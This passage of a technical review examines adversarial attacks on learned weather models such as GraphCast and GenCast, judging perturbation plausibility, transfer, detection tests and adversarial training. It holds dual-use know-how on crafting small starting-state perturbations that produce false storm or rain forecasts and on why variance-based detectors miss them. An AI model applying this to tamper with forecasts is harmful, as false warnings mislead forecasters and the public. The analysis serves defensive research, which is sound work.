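Two starting states with the same total error can lead to very different forecasts, depending on the spatial scales of that error. *HealDA* (2026), a study of a learned data assimilation system, attributes most error growth to scales of around 1,000 km, where mid-latitude storms develop. The system's analyses had too much error at those scales, and forecasts from them were less accurate than those from conventional analyses, even though errors grew at about the same rate in both. A plausible perturbation should therefore have a realistic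 distribution across scales as well as a realistic total size.

Many learned models produce forecasts with too little power at short wavelengths. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, trace this to training on squared error. A forecast that puts a sharp storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for the missing storm and once for the false one. A forecast with a weaker, broader storm receives a smaller penalty.

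Their calculation for a single wave shows the effect. Let the true amplitude have a typical size of 1, the forecast amplitude a size of s, and the correlation between them be r. The expected squared error is

s² + 1 − 2sr,

which is smallest when s = r. If the model can predict a wave only with a correlation of 0.5, a full-strength forecast has an error of 1, while a half-strength forecast has an error of 0.75. Training therefore rewards the model for halving the wave. Fine scales suffer most because they are the hardest to predict.

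Subich and colleagues changed the loss so that it scores amplitude and correlation separately:

(s − 1)² + 2 × max(s², 1) × (1 − r).

In the same example, the full-strength forecast now scores 1 and the half-strength forecast 1.25, so blurring no longer improves the score. The team reports that fine-tuning GraphCast with this loss reduced the finest scale it represents properly from 1,250 km to 160 km. The fine-tuned model also predicted stronger, more accurate tropical cyclones.

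A learned model that differs from a physics-based model isn't necessarily wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that much of what meteorologists know about error growth comes from numerical models that are themselves flawed. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) finds that errors in four learned ensemble models, including GenCast, do spread from small scales to large ones. It also raises the question of how much physical consistency a system built only for forecasting needs.

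### Cyclone attacks that control the track but blur the storm

Marco Froelich and Sebastian Engelke of the University of Geneva used attacks to study possible cyclones, so they needed realistic storms as well as altered tracks. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, a poster for the European Geosciences Union's May 2026 meeting, they attacked a quarter-degree version of GraphCast fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational analyses.

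Standard attacks controlled the cyclones' tracks effectively, but the resulting forecasts were blurrier than before and lacked realistic gradients of temperature, wind and geopotential (the height of pressure levels multiplied by gravity). The same happened with the version that Subich and colleagues had fine-tuned to keep fine detail. The abstract gives no numbers for how much sharpness the storms lost or how large the perturbations were.

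An attack could plausibly control a cyclone's track without producing a realistic storm. Sun notes in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* that large-scale winds largely determine a cyclone's path. An attacker can therefore move a storm by changing broad patterns, but a sharp eyewall (the ring of violent wind around the eye) requires detail over tens of kilometres.

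Froelich and Engelke connect the blurring to the spectral bias of neural networks. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil (2021) describes this bias as a tendency to learn low-frequency functions first, whose output changes slowly as the input changes. The frequency of a function is different from the frequency of patterns within an image or weather map, although her experiments suggest that the two are related. If a weather model relies mainly on broad patterns, an attacker following its gradients will mostly change broad patterns, and the forecast will respond at the same scales.

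Research on image classifiers supports part of this explanation. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020), attacks shifted from broad patterns to finer ones as the network trained, and the changes they needed became smaller. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) also links reliance on broad patterns to greater resistance to attack.

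The training loss can't be the whole cause of the blurring, because the blurring persisted in a model fine-tuned with a loss designed to prevent it. Low-frequency bias is one possible cause. Another is that the attack pushed GraphCast into states unlike its training data, where even the fine-tuned version may lose its sharpness. The attack's objective might also have rewarded the storm's position without rewarding its structure. Comparing the spectra of the perturbation and the forecast change would help separate these causes. Froelich and Engelke planned to use research on low-frequency bias to produce sharper storms, but they report no result in their abstract.

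### Steering GenCast towards less rain

Ueyama and colleagues tried to design their search to find physically plausible perturbations, because a perturbation that worked only by exploiting GenCast's faults would not help prevent real rain.

Their method alters a forecast while GenCast is generating it. At each noise level except the last, it nudges the denoiser's estimate of Z, the 12-hour change in the weather, towards less rain in the following 12-hour period:

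new Z = Z − λ × gradient of the average rain in the target box.

The guidance scale λ sets the strength of the nudge. GenCast then continues removing noise, which can correct changes that don't fit the rest of the weather. The perturbation is the difference between the guided state and the ordinary forecast for the same time. Each search took 8.4 seconds, about 40% less time than Imgrund and colleagues' attack.

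The guided perturbations were smaller than the attack's at every setting. In the examples the team shows, they moved some of the rain into neighbouring areas, whereas the attack removed almost all of it and changed little nearby. Moving the rain is more plausible because neither method removed any water vapour from the starting state. A stricter check would add up rain and water vapour over a wide area to see whether the missing water was still in the air.

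In the first of three plausibility tests, the team examined the height of the changes. The attack made its largest changes in the upper atmosphere, while the guided changes were concentrated in the lower and middle levels, where most heavy rain forms. The attack's budget, which sets a separate limit for each level, may explain part of this difference. If those limits follow the background error, they allow larger wind changes near the jet stream.

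The second test compared GenCast's internal representations of the altered states with those of real ERA5 states. The representations of the guided states were closer to the real ones. But this test favours a method that uses GenCast to keep its states plausible, and a physically wrong state can still have a representation similar to those of real states.

For the third test, the team fed the perturbations to GraphCast. This directly tested whether an attack on GenCast transfers to another learned model, which the earlier table of model pairs lists as unknown.

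| Method | Rain removed in GenCast | Rain removed in GraphCast | Share of the effect that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 95% | 48% | 50% |
| Guided, λ = 1,000 | 31% | 15% | 48% |
| Guided, λ = 5,000 | 72% | 43% | 60% |
| Guided, λ = 10,000 | 85% | 56% | 66% |

About half of the attack's effect transferred from GenCast to GraphCast, so it can't depend entirely on faults unique to GenCast. The strongest guided version transferred more of its effect than the attack did, but the gentlest transferred slightly less, so this test doesn't separate the two methods as clearly as the others do. In GraphCast, the attack disturbed rain outside the target box about as much as the stronger guided versions did. In GenCast, it had disturbed that rain more than four times as much as they did, so most of the extra disturbance was specific to GenCast.

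These figures are uncertain for two reasons. According to the paper, GraphCast received states 12 hours apart in the test, although its developers trained it on states six hours apart. The team also selected cases with extreme rain, and almost any disturbance is more likely to weaken an extreme peak than to strengthen it. Random perturbations of the same size would show how much of the reduction came from this selection, but the team did not report testing any.

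No physics-based model has confirmed the results. Ueyama and colleagues leave that test to future work and warn that an unbalanced perturbation may quickly decay in such a model. Imbalance is likely because they changed temperature and wind but not geopotential. Even if guidance produced matching geopotential changes, the final perturbation left them out.

### What each plausibility test would miss

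Each published test can accept a perturbation that a meteorologist would reject.

| Test | Used for | Implausible change that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | FourCastNet attack (WAAPO) | Broad warming with no change in pressure |
| Autocorrelation (how closely values resemble those nearby in space and time) | FABLE | 10 K added to every value |
| Mean and variance of each variable | GenCast attack | A smooth pattern with its values shuffled between grid points |
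| Range of observed values | GraphCast attack (Cyc-Attack) | A Siberian winter temperature in the Amazon |
| Height of the changes | Guided diffusion | Changes at the right height with the wind reversed |
| GenCast's internal representation | Guided diffusion | A state that GenCast wrongly treats as normal |
| Transfer to GraphCast | Guided diffusion | A change that exploits a fault common to both models |

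Using several tests together can catch some problems that individual tests miss. FABLE, for instance, also measures the average size of the change, which would reveal the extra 10 K. But tests of smoothness, autocorrelation, variance and range are applied to each variable separately, so even together they can miss physically inconsistent relationships between variables.

Suppose a perturbation raises the 500 hPa level in one area and adds the matching clockwise wind, as balance requires in the northern hemisphere. Reversing the wind change leaves its size, smoothness and autocorrelation the same. The air now circulates the wrong way around the high, but any test applied to each variable's perturbation separately would give both versions the same score.

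### Testing against the background-error covariance

Forecasting centres already have a tool that accounts for these links. The background-error covariance, B, describes how large the errors in each variable usually are and how they vary together across variables, heights and places. Data assimilation uses it to decide how an observation of wind should also change nearby pressure and temperature. A perturbation d can be scored against it with

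dᵀ B⁻¹ d,

which is low for common patterns of error and high for rare ones.

For example, background errors in the slope of a pressure level and in the wind that should accompany it might have a correlation of 0.8. Changes in each are measured in units of its background error, with the matching direction counted as positive. If both change by +1, the score is 1.1. If the slope changes by +1 and the wind by −1, the score is 10. Real errors have an average score of 2. The two perturbations are the same size in each variable, but the mismatched one is much less likely to occur.

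At 7% of that size, even the mismatched perturbation scores only 0.05, which looks harmless. If the correlation were 0.999, it would score about 10, because real errors almost never depart from so strong a correlation. A perturbation can therefore be far smaller than the background error and still be very unlikely. The test should also compare the perturbation with real errors scaled down to the same size, so that it can detect an unusual pattern even when the perturbation is small.

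An attacker could also use the background-error covariance matrix B during the search, by projecting each update onto patterns that are likely under B. More simply, the attacker could build the perturbation from differences between members of an ensemble of data assimilations, like those Selz and Craig used as realistic noise. Adding or scaling these differences approximately preserves their balance.

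No published attack on a learned weather model appears to have used an operational background-error covariance, either to constrain the perturbations or to test them afterwards. Repeating the GenCast attack with this constraint would show how much of its effect depends on patterns that real analysis errors rarely contain.

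## Which findings from image classifiers apply to weather models

Attacks on weather models use methods from image-classifier research that began about ten years earlier. That research also produced explanations of why tiny perturbations work, why they transfer between networks and why so many defences fail. Most of these findings apply at least partly to weather models, but the usual reason for calling a changed answer an error does not.

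Image classifiers are still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, even when trained to resist them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 classifiers trained this way. The most robust one for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker can shift every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on unaltered pictures, but ordinary classifiers usually score close to zero under attack. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories, 30 robust models averaged 46.69% when the attacker was limited to 4 steps. The newest CIFAR-10 models in the comparison date from 2024, so either progress has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting their models.

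### Would the real atmosphere have changed too?

The argument that a fooled classifier has made a mistake is short:

1. The photograph shows a cat.
2. Changing each pixel slightly leaves it a photograph of a cat.
3. The classifier answers "cat" before the change and "dog" after it.
4. So the second answer is wrong.

For a weather model, the same argument would run:

1. From the starting state x, the atmosphere would stay calm over the target city.
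2. From the altered state x + d, it would stay calm too.
3. The model forecasts calm weather from x and a storm from x + d.
4. So the model responds wrongly to d.

The second premise, that the perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged, can be checked for the cat by looking at the picture, but nobody can check it directly for the atmosphere. It may be false there, because some small disturbances do grow into storms. Ueyama and colleagues point out that no observations exist of what follows an altered state, so forecast errors can't show whether the altered forecast is valid. Nothing supports the premise in the unlimited attack on FourCastNet by Arif and colleagues, because the perturbation could replace the starting state with another day's weather.

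If f is the model's forecast and A the real atmosphere's development, the model's error in responding to d is

[ f(x + d) − f(x) ] − [ A(x + d) − A(x) ].

Suppose a perturbation raises the forecast temperature by 25 °C. If the real atmosphere would also warm by 25 °C from the altered state, the error in the model's response is zero. If it would warm by 2 °C, the model exaggerates the warming by 23 °C. The attack papers measure only the change in the forecast.

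A false warning does the same harm whether the model exaggerates the atmosphere's sensitivity to a perturbation or reproduces it correctly. In both cases the storm doesn't come, because the real atmosphere was never in the perturbed state. Developers can try to make an exaggerating model less sensitive. If the sensitivity is real, however, even a perfect model would forecast the storm from the perturbed state, and a model that ignored the perturbation would also miss real storms that begin that way. Forecasters would then need better or better-protected observations instead.

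A real sensitivity also matters without an attack. If the perturbation d is well within the analysis error and has a plausible pattern, forecasters cannot tell whether the atmosphere is in state x or x + d. The storm could therefore occur, and a good ensemble should give it a small probability.

Some forecasts are wrong however the real atmosphere would respond to the perturbation. For example, no tiny change to the atmosphere would bring Leipzig to 51 °C two days later, so a model that forecasts this has made an error. If the model instead forecasts an ordinary storm, that could be an error, or it could match how the real atmosphere would respond.

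Researchers could distinguish a real sensitivity from a fault in the learned model by running a physics-based model from both x and x + d and comparing the change over the target with the change in the learned model. Similar changes would suggest a real sensitivity, while a much smaller change in the physics-based model would suggest a fault in the learned one. Because physics-based models also have faults, the test should cover several of them and many dates.

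Two controls would make the result easier to interpret: random noise of the same size and smoothness, and a perturbation of the same size optimised for the physics-based model. The second shows roughly the most that a perturbation of this size can change the physics-based forecast. If it raises the city's forecast temperature by only 3 °C, a learned model whose forecast rises by 25 °C is far too sensitive.

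A weak response could also mean that d is out of balance, because a physics-based model sheds unbalanced changes as waves within hours. Researchers could split d into a balanced and an unbalanced part and run each through both models. If the learned model's storm depends on the unbalanced part, that dependence is still a fault, since the real atmosphere would shed that part too. The attack papers report no such experiment.

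Image classifiers can also react too little to changes in their input. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that classifiers hardened against perturbations can ignore small changes that turn one handwritten digit into another. Learned weather models show a similar insensitivity when they fail to reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny differences in initial conditions. Feeding them perturbations that grow quickly in a physics-based model would show whether they also underreact to larger, more realistic changes.

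### Many small effects in the same direction

Goodfellow and his co-authors explained the misclassified panda by local linearity. Over small distances, a network behaves almost like a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker moves each input by e in the helpful direction, the output changes by

e × ( |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ| ),

where g₁ to gₙ are the slopes. Take a photograph with 150,528 colour values, a slope of 0.001 for each and an e of 0.01. The output changes by 1.5. With random signs most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is 0.004.

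The linear explanation of adversarial examples in image classifiers also fits weather models well. Pangu-Weather responded almost linearly to noise over a thousandfold range of sizes, and SFNO's forecasts of Storm Xynthia rose and fell by similar amounts when researchers added and subtracted the same pattern.

The FABLE experiments seem to point the other way, but a perfectly linear model could give the same result. On the retrained FourCastNet, Deng and colleagues found that the one-step fast gradient sign method missed the target temperatures by a total of 21.3 standardised units, compared with 0.63 for ALA, which takes many steps. A single step of fixed size can overshoot because it moves every input by the full amount, even when a tenth of that would reach the target. Repeating the one-step attack at several sizes would settle this, because in a linear model half the step produces half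 the change.

However, local linearity is not a defect in a weather model, because the real atmosphere also responds almost linearly to small changes for a day or two. This is why adjoint calculations work. Linearity explains why an attacker needs so little computation to find a harmful perturbation, but it does not establish whether the model's response is wrong.

### Fragile patterns and transfer

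Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2019. They argued that classifiers rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a small perturbation can change. To test this, they altered photographs until a network misclassified them, then labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these photographs still classified ordinary ones correctly far more often than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that are useful for recognising real objects.

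When an image classifier responds to a pattern that people can't see, the pattern looks like a quirk of the network, but a similarly subtle pattern in the atmosphere may be the start of a storm. For example, the thin filament of moisture that fed Xynthia was easy to alter and strongly affected the wind a day and a half later. SFNO's unexplained sensitivity to conditions high in the atmosphere is closer to the classifier case if it comes from a spurious relationship that happened to help in training.

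Repeating the 2019 experiment directly with weather models would reveal little, because a slightly perturbed starting state still contains nearly all the real weather, and a new model could learn to forecast from the real weather alone. A better experiment would train a network only on the perturbations and the forecast changes they cause, then test whether it predicts how the differences between real ensemble members grow.

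Fragile patterns also help explain why perturbations transfer between models. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations made for one classifier often cause others to misclassify images, including classifiers trained on different pictures. If networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns, a perturbation that changes those patterns should affect them all. Most learned weather models are trained on the same archive, ERA5, so this explanation implies substantial transfer between them. The partial transfer of rain suppression from GenCast to GraphCast is consistent with this, but it could also occur because both models share a sensitivity with the real atmosphere.

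Testing the perturbation on other models could distinguish these explanations. If it affects every network trained on ERA5 but does not affect a network trained on climate simulations, it probably exploits a pattern specific to ERA5. If it also affects a physics-based model, the pattern is more likely to be a real feature of the atmosphere.

Yanpei Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that perturbations made for one image classifier often caused a second to give a wrong answer, but rarely the specific one the attacker had chosen. The main attacks on weather models all aim for a specific outcome, but this limitation may not prevent them from working on a second model, because a forecast can move part of the way towards a target. A false storm at half the intended strength may still be enough to trigger a warning.

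### When the attack is too weak

Image researchers learned to distrust defences that had been tested only against standard attacks. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on gradient masking, which makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker without removing its vulnerability. They designed attacks for each of the seven, defeating six completely and one partly.

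AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, later became the standard test. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that the reported robustness of most was more than ten percentage points too high. The difference is usually smaller for recent models, but it can still change their ranking. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one ImageNet classifier scores 48.4% and another 46.0% under 100 steps of projected gradient descent, but under the stronger AutoAttack the second is slightly ahead, at 43.1% to 42.4%.

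Weather models and the tools that analyze their output can mask gradients unintentionally. GenCast appeared robust to two older attacks because it makes many denoising calls and starts from random noise, but Imgrund and colleagues then designed an attack that worked against it. The threshold rules in TempestExtremes give no useful gradient, but researchers obtained one by training a neural network to imitate them.

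Image researchers check for gradient masking by testing whether gradient-based attacks beat random noise, whether iterative attacks beat one-step attacks, and whether allowing larger perturbations makes attacks more effective. FABLE's regional temperature tests pass the first two checks. Random noise missed the target by 2.2 standardised units, the one-step method by 0.75, and the iterative attacks by 0.36 to 0.42.

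The result is less clear for regional rainfall. Forecasts missed their targets by 69.0 with random noise and by 63.0 with the best iterative attack. Larger perturbation budgets brought the forecasts closer to the target, so the gradients were of some use. Some targets were as high as the maximum in the data, so the model may be unable to forecast that much rain from any similar input.

Running Cyc-Attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation would also help explain why it failed to move Hurricane Zeta by 755 km. Without a limit, an attacker could add a storm to GraphCast's starting state at the target location. If the search still failed, the likely cause would be the optimiser rather than GraphCast's robustness.

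A model that withstands one kind of attack may fail against another. *Auto-ART* also describes a benchmark that tested 16 image models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. In the worst case across attacks, accuracy fell below random guessing. Similarly, a weather model that withstands perturbations with a limited standard deviation could fail against a few large local changes.

### Forecasts instead of labels

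A classifier's label changes abruptly when an input crosses a decision boundary, so researchers can count how many labels an attack changes. A weather forecast has no such boundary, so an attack can succeed to any degree. One FABLE experiment on regional temperature shows how the result changes as a stronger penalty shrinks the perturbation. All values are in standardised units.

| Average change to the input | Total miss at the target |
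|---|---|
| 0.0301 | 0.38 |
| 0.0135 | 0.39 |
| 0.0025 | 0.46 |
| 0.0006 | 0.57 |
| 0.0004 | 2.05 |

Making the average change 50 times smaller increased the miss by only about half. With a slightly smaller change, the attack barely outperformed random noise. A test at a single perturbation budget could therefore make the same model look fragile or safe, depending on the budget. The penalty also alters the perturbation's pattern, so size may not be the only cause. Decision boundaries like those of a classifier reappear when somebody acts on the forecast, for example by issuing a warning above a certain wind speed. The choice of threshold then partly determines the attack's success rate.

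A weather model also runs repeatedly on its own output, whereas a classifier processes each picture once. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) compares how five models respond to noise of one standard deviation during long rollouts. Aurora and SFNO removed the noise and produced realistic weather. Pangu-Weather removed much of it but drifted into unrealistic fields, and the noise severely disrupted GraphCast and AIFS. At ten standard deviations, SFNO's error grew rapidly, while the errors of Aurora and AIFS levelled off. Noise this strong is far beyond any analysis error, but the differences suggest that a result from one weather model may not apply to another. A constant error also doesn't prove that a model has recovered, since two unrelated but realistic forecasts differ by a roughly constant amount.

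A small limit on pixel changes is usually enough to ensure that an image still shows the same object, but the same kind of limit on a weather model's starting state still allows physically inconsistent combinations of wind, pressure and temperature.

Forecasters replace a weather model's starting state every few hours, whereas a photograph stays the same. Replacing the state can cut an attack short or prolong it, so an attacker would benefit from a single pattern that works on any day. Image researchers have found patterns, called universal perturbations, that fool a classifier on most pictures. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that an attacker without access to a weather model's weights would probably need one.

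Vonich and Hakim improved GraphCast forecasts far more with changes tailored to each starting time than with the average of those changes, which gives some reason to doubt that a strong universal perturbation exists for weather. However, they were not looking for a universal pattern, and each of their forecasts had a different target. A fairer test would optimise one perturbation over hundreds of starting states for a single aim, such as stronger wind over one city, and then try it on dates left out of the search.

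## Detection, noise training and adversarial training as defences

A forecasting centre could try to detect an altered starting state, train its model to react less to small changes, or compare the forecast with one from a different kind of model. Most of the evidence so far concerns detection. Support for the other two comes mainly from theory and from results in other fields.

### Testing for extra noise

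Forecasting centres already screen observations with hand-written rules that check whether each observation agrees with its neighbours and with earlier values, and whether it is reasonably close to the best estimate. Imgrund and colleagues consider these rules too weak to catch the attack on GenCast, which changes each value only slightly. They therefore checked whether the variance test mentioned earlier could detect the attack under conditions that favour the defender.

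They assume that the defender knows the variance σ² of the natural errors exactly. The test adds up the squared errors in a state:

T = sum of (error² / σ²).

Without an attack, T follows a chi-square distribution with mean n, the number of values tested, and standard deviation √(2n). The defender raises an alarm when T exceeds a threshold, and the threshold determines the false-alarm rate.

A one-degree GenCast state has about 5.47 million values, so the standard deviation of T is about 3,300. Attacks that produced a false extreme forecast of wind or heat increased the noise by about 0.08% on average. This raises the variance by 0.16% and T by about 8,800, or 2.6 standard deviations. The table shows how often the test would detect an attack if it used every value in one state.

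| False-alarm rate | Noise increase of 0.05% | Noise increase of 0.08% | Noise increase of 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 25% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 11% | 41% | over 99.9% |

The detection rates that Imgrund and colleagues report for their own attack are much lower.

| Attack | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
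| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| New attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

Each rate was calculated at the noise level the attack needed to produce an extreme forecast, even if that level exceeded the budget. The two older attacks need more noise, so they are easier to detect.

The paper does not state the false-alarm rate. But this test raises an alarm at least as often during an attack as without one, so the false-alarm rate cannot exceed 0.20% if all three variables share a threshold. At that rate, the calculation above gives a detection rate of 41% for wind and temperature, compared with the reported 3%. The gap may arise because the researchers tested fewer values at a time. A test on a single variable at all 13 heights, or about 850,000 values, would catch about 3% of attacks. Variation between attacks could also lower the detection rate, but only if nearly all of them needed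 far less noise than the average. The public code should show which explanation is right.

The researchers present their result as the best case for the defender, but testing both altered input states together would raise the calculated rate from 41% to about 80%.

In practice the test would still fail, because no forecasting centre knows its errors that precisely. If natural errors were 1% larger than usual on a given day, the variance would rise by 2%, more than ten times the effect of the attack. The centre also can't measure the errors directly. It can only compare the analysis with something else that contains errors, such as the background.

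### Looking for a pattern

A variance test does not account for where the changes are, so shuffling the errors between grid points would leave T the same. But the attack works because of its pattern, and a test for that pattern can be far more sensitive.

Suppose the defender knows the pattern and measures how strongly it appears in the errors. If the perturbation is a share ε of the background error, and natural errors are independent, it moves the two tests by

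variance test: ε² √(n/2) standard deviations
pattern test: ε √n standard deviations.

For the average wind or temperature attack, ε is about 0.04.

| Independent values in the natural error | Variance test | Pattern test |
|---|---|---|
| 5.47 million | 2.6 | 94 |
| 40,000 | 0.2 | 8 |

The second row is more realistic, because errors at neighbouring points and in related variables vary together. The pattern test does much better in both rows because it does not square the small number ε.

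The defender doesn't know the attacker's pattern, but can compute likely ones by running the same attack. Covering 1,000 cities and three kinds of event would take 3,000 patterns. At roughly a minute each, they would take about 50 hours on one processor, or one hour on 50 processors. With an alarm threshold of five standard deviations, the chance of a false alarm across all 3,000 patterns would be below 0.1%. For the case in the second row of the table, the defender's pattern would need a correlation of about 0.6 with the attacker's to reach that threshold half the time.

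It is unclear whether two runs of the attack produce similar patterns, because each run uses different random noise and Imgrund and colleagues don't report how much the perturbations resemble one another. An easy first test would be to correlate the perturbations from two runs for the same city and date. An attacker could also choose a pattern that resembles common analysis errors.

Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence, but their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a test of total noise would miss the attack. Later in the paper they acknowledge that other tests, such as checks for physical inconsistencies, might do better. They caution that measurement errors also cause such inconsistencies, and that an anomaly detector may flag real extreme weather because it is unusual by definition.

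Mahendran and colleagues suggest monitoring the model's input with tests for changes in its distribution, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This test would not detect the GenCast attack in raw temperature maps. A perturbation of 0.04 K barely widens a distribution with a standard deviation of 21 K, and the gap is about 10,000 times too small for the test to detect on a one-degree map. The test could catch cruder attacks, such as the FourCastNet attack that changed temperatures by more than 10 K. Monitoring the difference between the analysis and the background would be more sensitive because subtracting the background removes most of the ordinary weather.

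### Anomaly detectors on FABLE and Cyc-Attack

Deng and colleagues tested three standard anomaly detectors on FABLE, the attack that puts most of its changes into fine patterns. They split each input into coarse and fine components and gave the detectors summary statistics of both. One detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to learn the main patterns of variation and flags inputs that don't fit them. Isolation Forest divides the data at random and flags inputs that separate from the rest after few divisions. Local Outlier Factor flags inputs that are farther from their neighbours than those neighbours are from one another.

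For Isolation Forest, Deng and colleagues report a recall of 0.95, which means that it flagged 95% of the altered inputs. Its precision was 0.65, so 35% of its alarms were false. For every 100 altered inputs, it raised 95 correct alarms and

95 × (1 / 0.65 − 1) ≈ 51

false ones. Turning this into a false-alarm rate requires the number of clean inputs, which the table of results leaves out. The last two columns below show two possibilities.

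| Detector | Altered inputs flagged | Precision | Clean inputs flagged, if as many clean as altered | Clean inputs flagged, if half as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 7% | 0.66 | 4% | 7% |
| Isolation Forest | 95% | 0.65 | 51% | about 100% |
| Local Outlier Factor | 53% | 0.64 | 30% | 60% |

The second possibility fits the scores better. A detector that cannot tell altered inputs from unaltered ones has a precision equal to the share of inputs that are altered, however many it flags. All three detectors had a precision of about 0.65, although they flagged from 7% to 95% of the altered inputs. Detectors that were guessing would have this precision if two-thirds of the inputs were altered.

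Deng and colleagues take the results as a sign that detection needs more sophisticated methods such as Isolation Forest. They base this on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Isolation Forest scored 0.77. But if two-thirds of the inputs were altered, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.80. Even with equal numbers of clean and altered inputs, Isolation Forest would flag about half of the clean ones, so a centre that runs four forecasts a day would get about two false alarms daily.

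The detectors worked against random noise. The PCA detector flagged every noisy input, with a precision of 0.97, but only 36% of inputs altered by the fast gradient sign method and between 9% and 14% of those altered by the other iterative attacks. The inputs contain a single variable on a very coarse grid, so the detectors could not check whether temperature, wind and pressure agreed.

Cyc-Attack's altered forecasts were much easier to detect. In an earlier version of their cyclone paper, Deng and colleagues report that three detectors caught 84 to 87% of them with a precision of 0.98 to 1.00, or fewer than two false alarms per 100 altered forecasts. The detectors caught every forecast altered by the older attacks. Allowing larger changes made the false track easier to produce but also easier to detect.

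That result applies to attacks on finished forecasts, which can edit each time step separately. If an attack changes the starting state instead, GraphCast produces the forecast from it, so the time steps should be more consistent with each other and the detectors might catch fewer attacks. None of these tests involved an attacker who knew the detector and tried to avoid it.

A useful detector also needs a very low false-alarm rate because attacks would be rare. A detector that checks four starting states a day and wrongly flags 1% of them raises about 15 false alarms a year. With one attack every ten years, forecasters would see about 150 false alarms for each real one. They could still run extra checks on 15 days a year, but they couldn't treat an alarm as proof of an attack.

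### Training on noisy starting states

Developers could instead make the model less sensitive by adding random noise to its inputs during training, which adds almost no computation. Alvaro Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues at DeepMind used this method in 2020 for networks that simulate water and sand, so that the networks would learn to correct errors that accumulate over a long rollout. He later worked on the weather models GraphCast and GenCast.

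For small, independent noise of size s, the average training loss becomes roughly

ordinary loss + s² × (g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²),

where g₁ to gₙ are the factors by which the model stretches different patterns. Training therefore reduces the sum of all the squared factors, while an attacker needs only one large factor.

In the earlier linear model with 21 million values, one pattern grows fivefold and the rest shrink by half. The squared growth factors add up to about 5.25 million, of which the growing pattern contributes 25, or 0.0005%, so training on noise would do almost nothing to make the network dampen that pattern. Smoother noise, with about 40,000 independent values, would be a better choice because it would raise the share to 0.25%, but most of the training would still act on patterns that attackers don't use.

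Noise can also teach the model to ignore real weather. Suppose a pattern in the starting state has a typical size of v and the training noise in the same pattern has a size of s. The most accurate linear response is then the correct one multiplied by

v² / (v² + s²).

With s at 0.3, the model keeps 92% of its response to a pattern of size 1, but only 10% of its response to a pattern of size 0.1. A thin filament of moisture like the one that fed Storm Xynthia could be one of these smaller patterns. If the noise matches real analysis error, some loss of response is appropriate, because a forecaster shouldn't rely on details that the analysis can't measure. But ERA5 states already contain natural errors, so adding full-sized noise would count those errors twice.

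A useful experiment would fine-tune GenCast with smooth noise of several sizes and repeat the published attack on each version. It should also measure ordinary forecast accuracy and the response to patterns that grow in a physics-based model.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces random noise with the most harmful perturbation the developer can find. Aleksander Madry and colleagues made it the standard defence for image classifiers with a 2018 paper. The developer looks for weights w that

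minimise the average of [ maximum over d of D( f(x + d; w), y ) ], subject to size(d) ≤ e.

Here D measures the forecast error and y is the correct forecast. For each training example, the software first attacks the current model to find the perturbation d, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on x + d. It has to repeat the attack throughout training because a perturbation that causes a large error may no longer do so once the weights change.

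Each attack round takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step, so training with a ten-round attack takes about 11 times as much compute as ordinary training. The multiple is higher for GenCast because an ordinary training step calls the denoiser once, while each round of the published attack calls it twice per 12-hour step. The table multiplies the developers' reported training times by these factors.

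| Model | Ordinary training | With a ten-round attack |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | 16 hours on 64 processors | about 7 days |
| GraphCast | 4 weeks on 32 processors | about 10 months |
| GenCast, attacked over 12 hours | 5 days on 32 processors | about 3.5 months |
| GenCast, attacked over two days | 5 days on 32 processors | about 13 months |

Imgrund and colleagues expect adversarial training to require too much compute or to make forecasts less accurate, and they leave it to future work. The compute objection applies more to GenCast and GraphCast than to FourCastNet. Developers could limit the extra compute by using adversarial examples only in a short final stage of training. Generating them with a single-step attack would roughly double the compute for that stage. Image researchers have found that such attacks can work well in training, although the resulting models are sometimes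 not robust to stronger attacks.

Choosing the target y is harder. If y remains the weather that followed the original state, the model learns to ignore the perturbation d even when the real atmosphere would have responded to it. Deng and colleagues suggest training on FABLE's altered inputs with the true forecasts as targets, but they do not test this.

A physics-based model could supply a more suitable y by forecasting from the perturbed state. A ten-day forecast takes about an hour of supercomputer time, so 10,000 two-day forecasts would take about 80 days. The developer would then have to repeat some of them as the network changed and new perturbations became harmful.

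Mahendran and colleagues recommend training on adversarial examples only where the model reacts strongly to a small change when it shouldn't. This is sensible, but identifying those cases requires a physics-based model or another independent check. They also expect adversarial training to smooth the model's response, which could make its forecasts less accurate and less confident.

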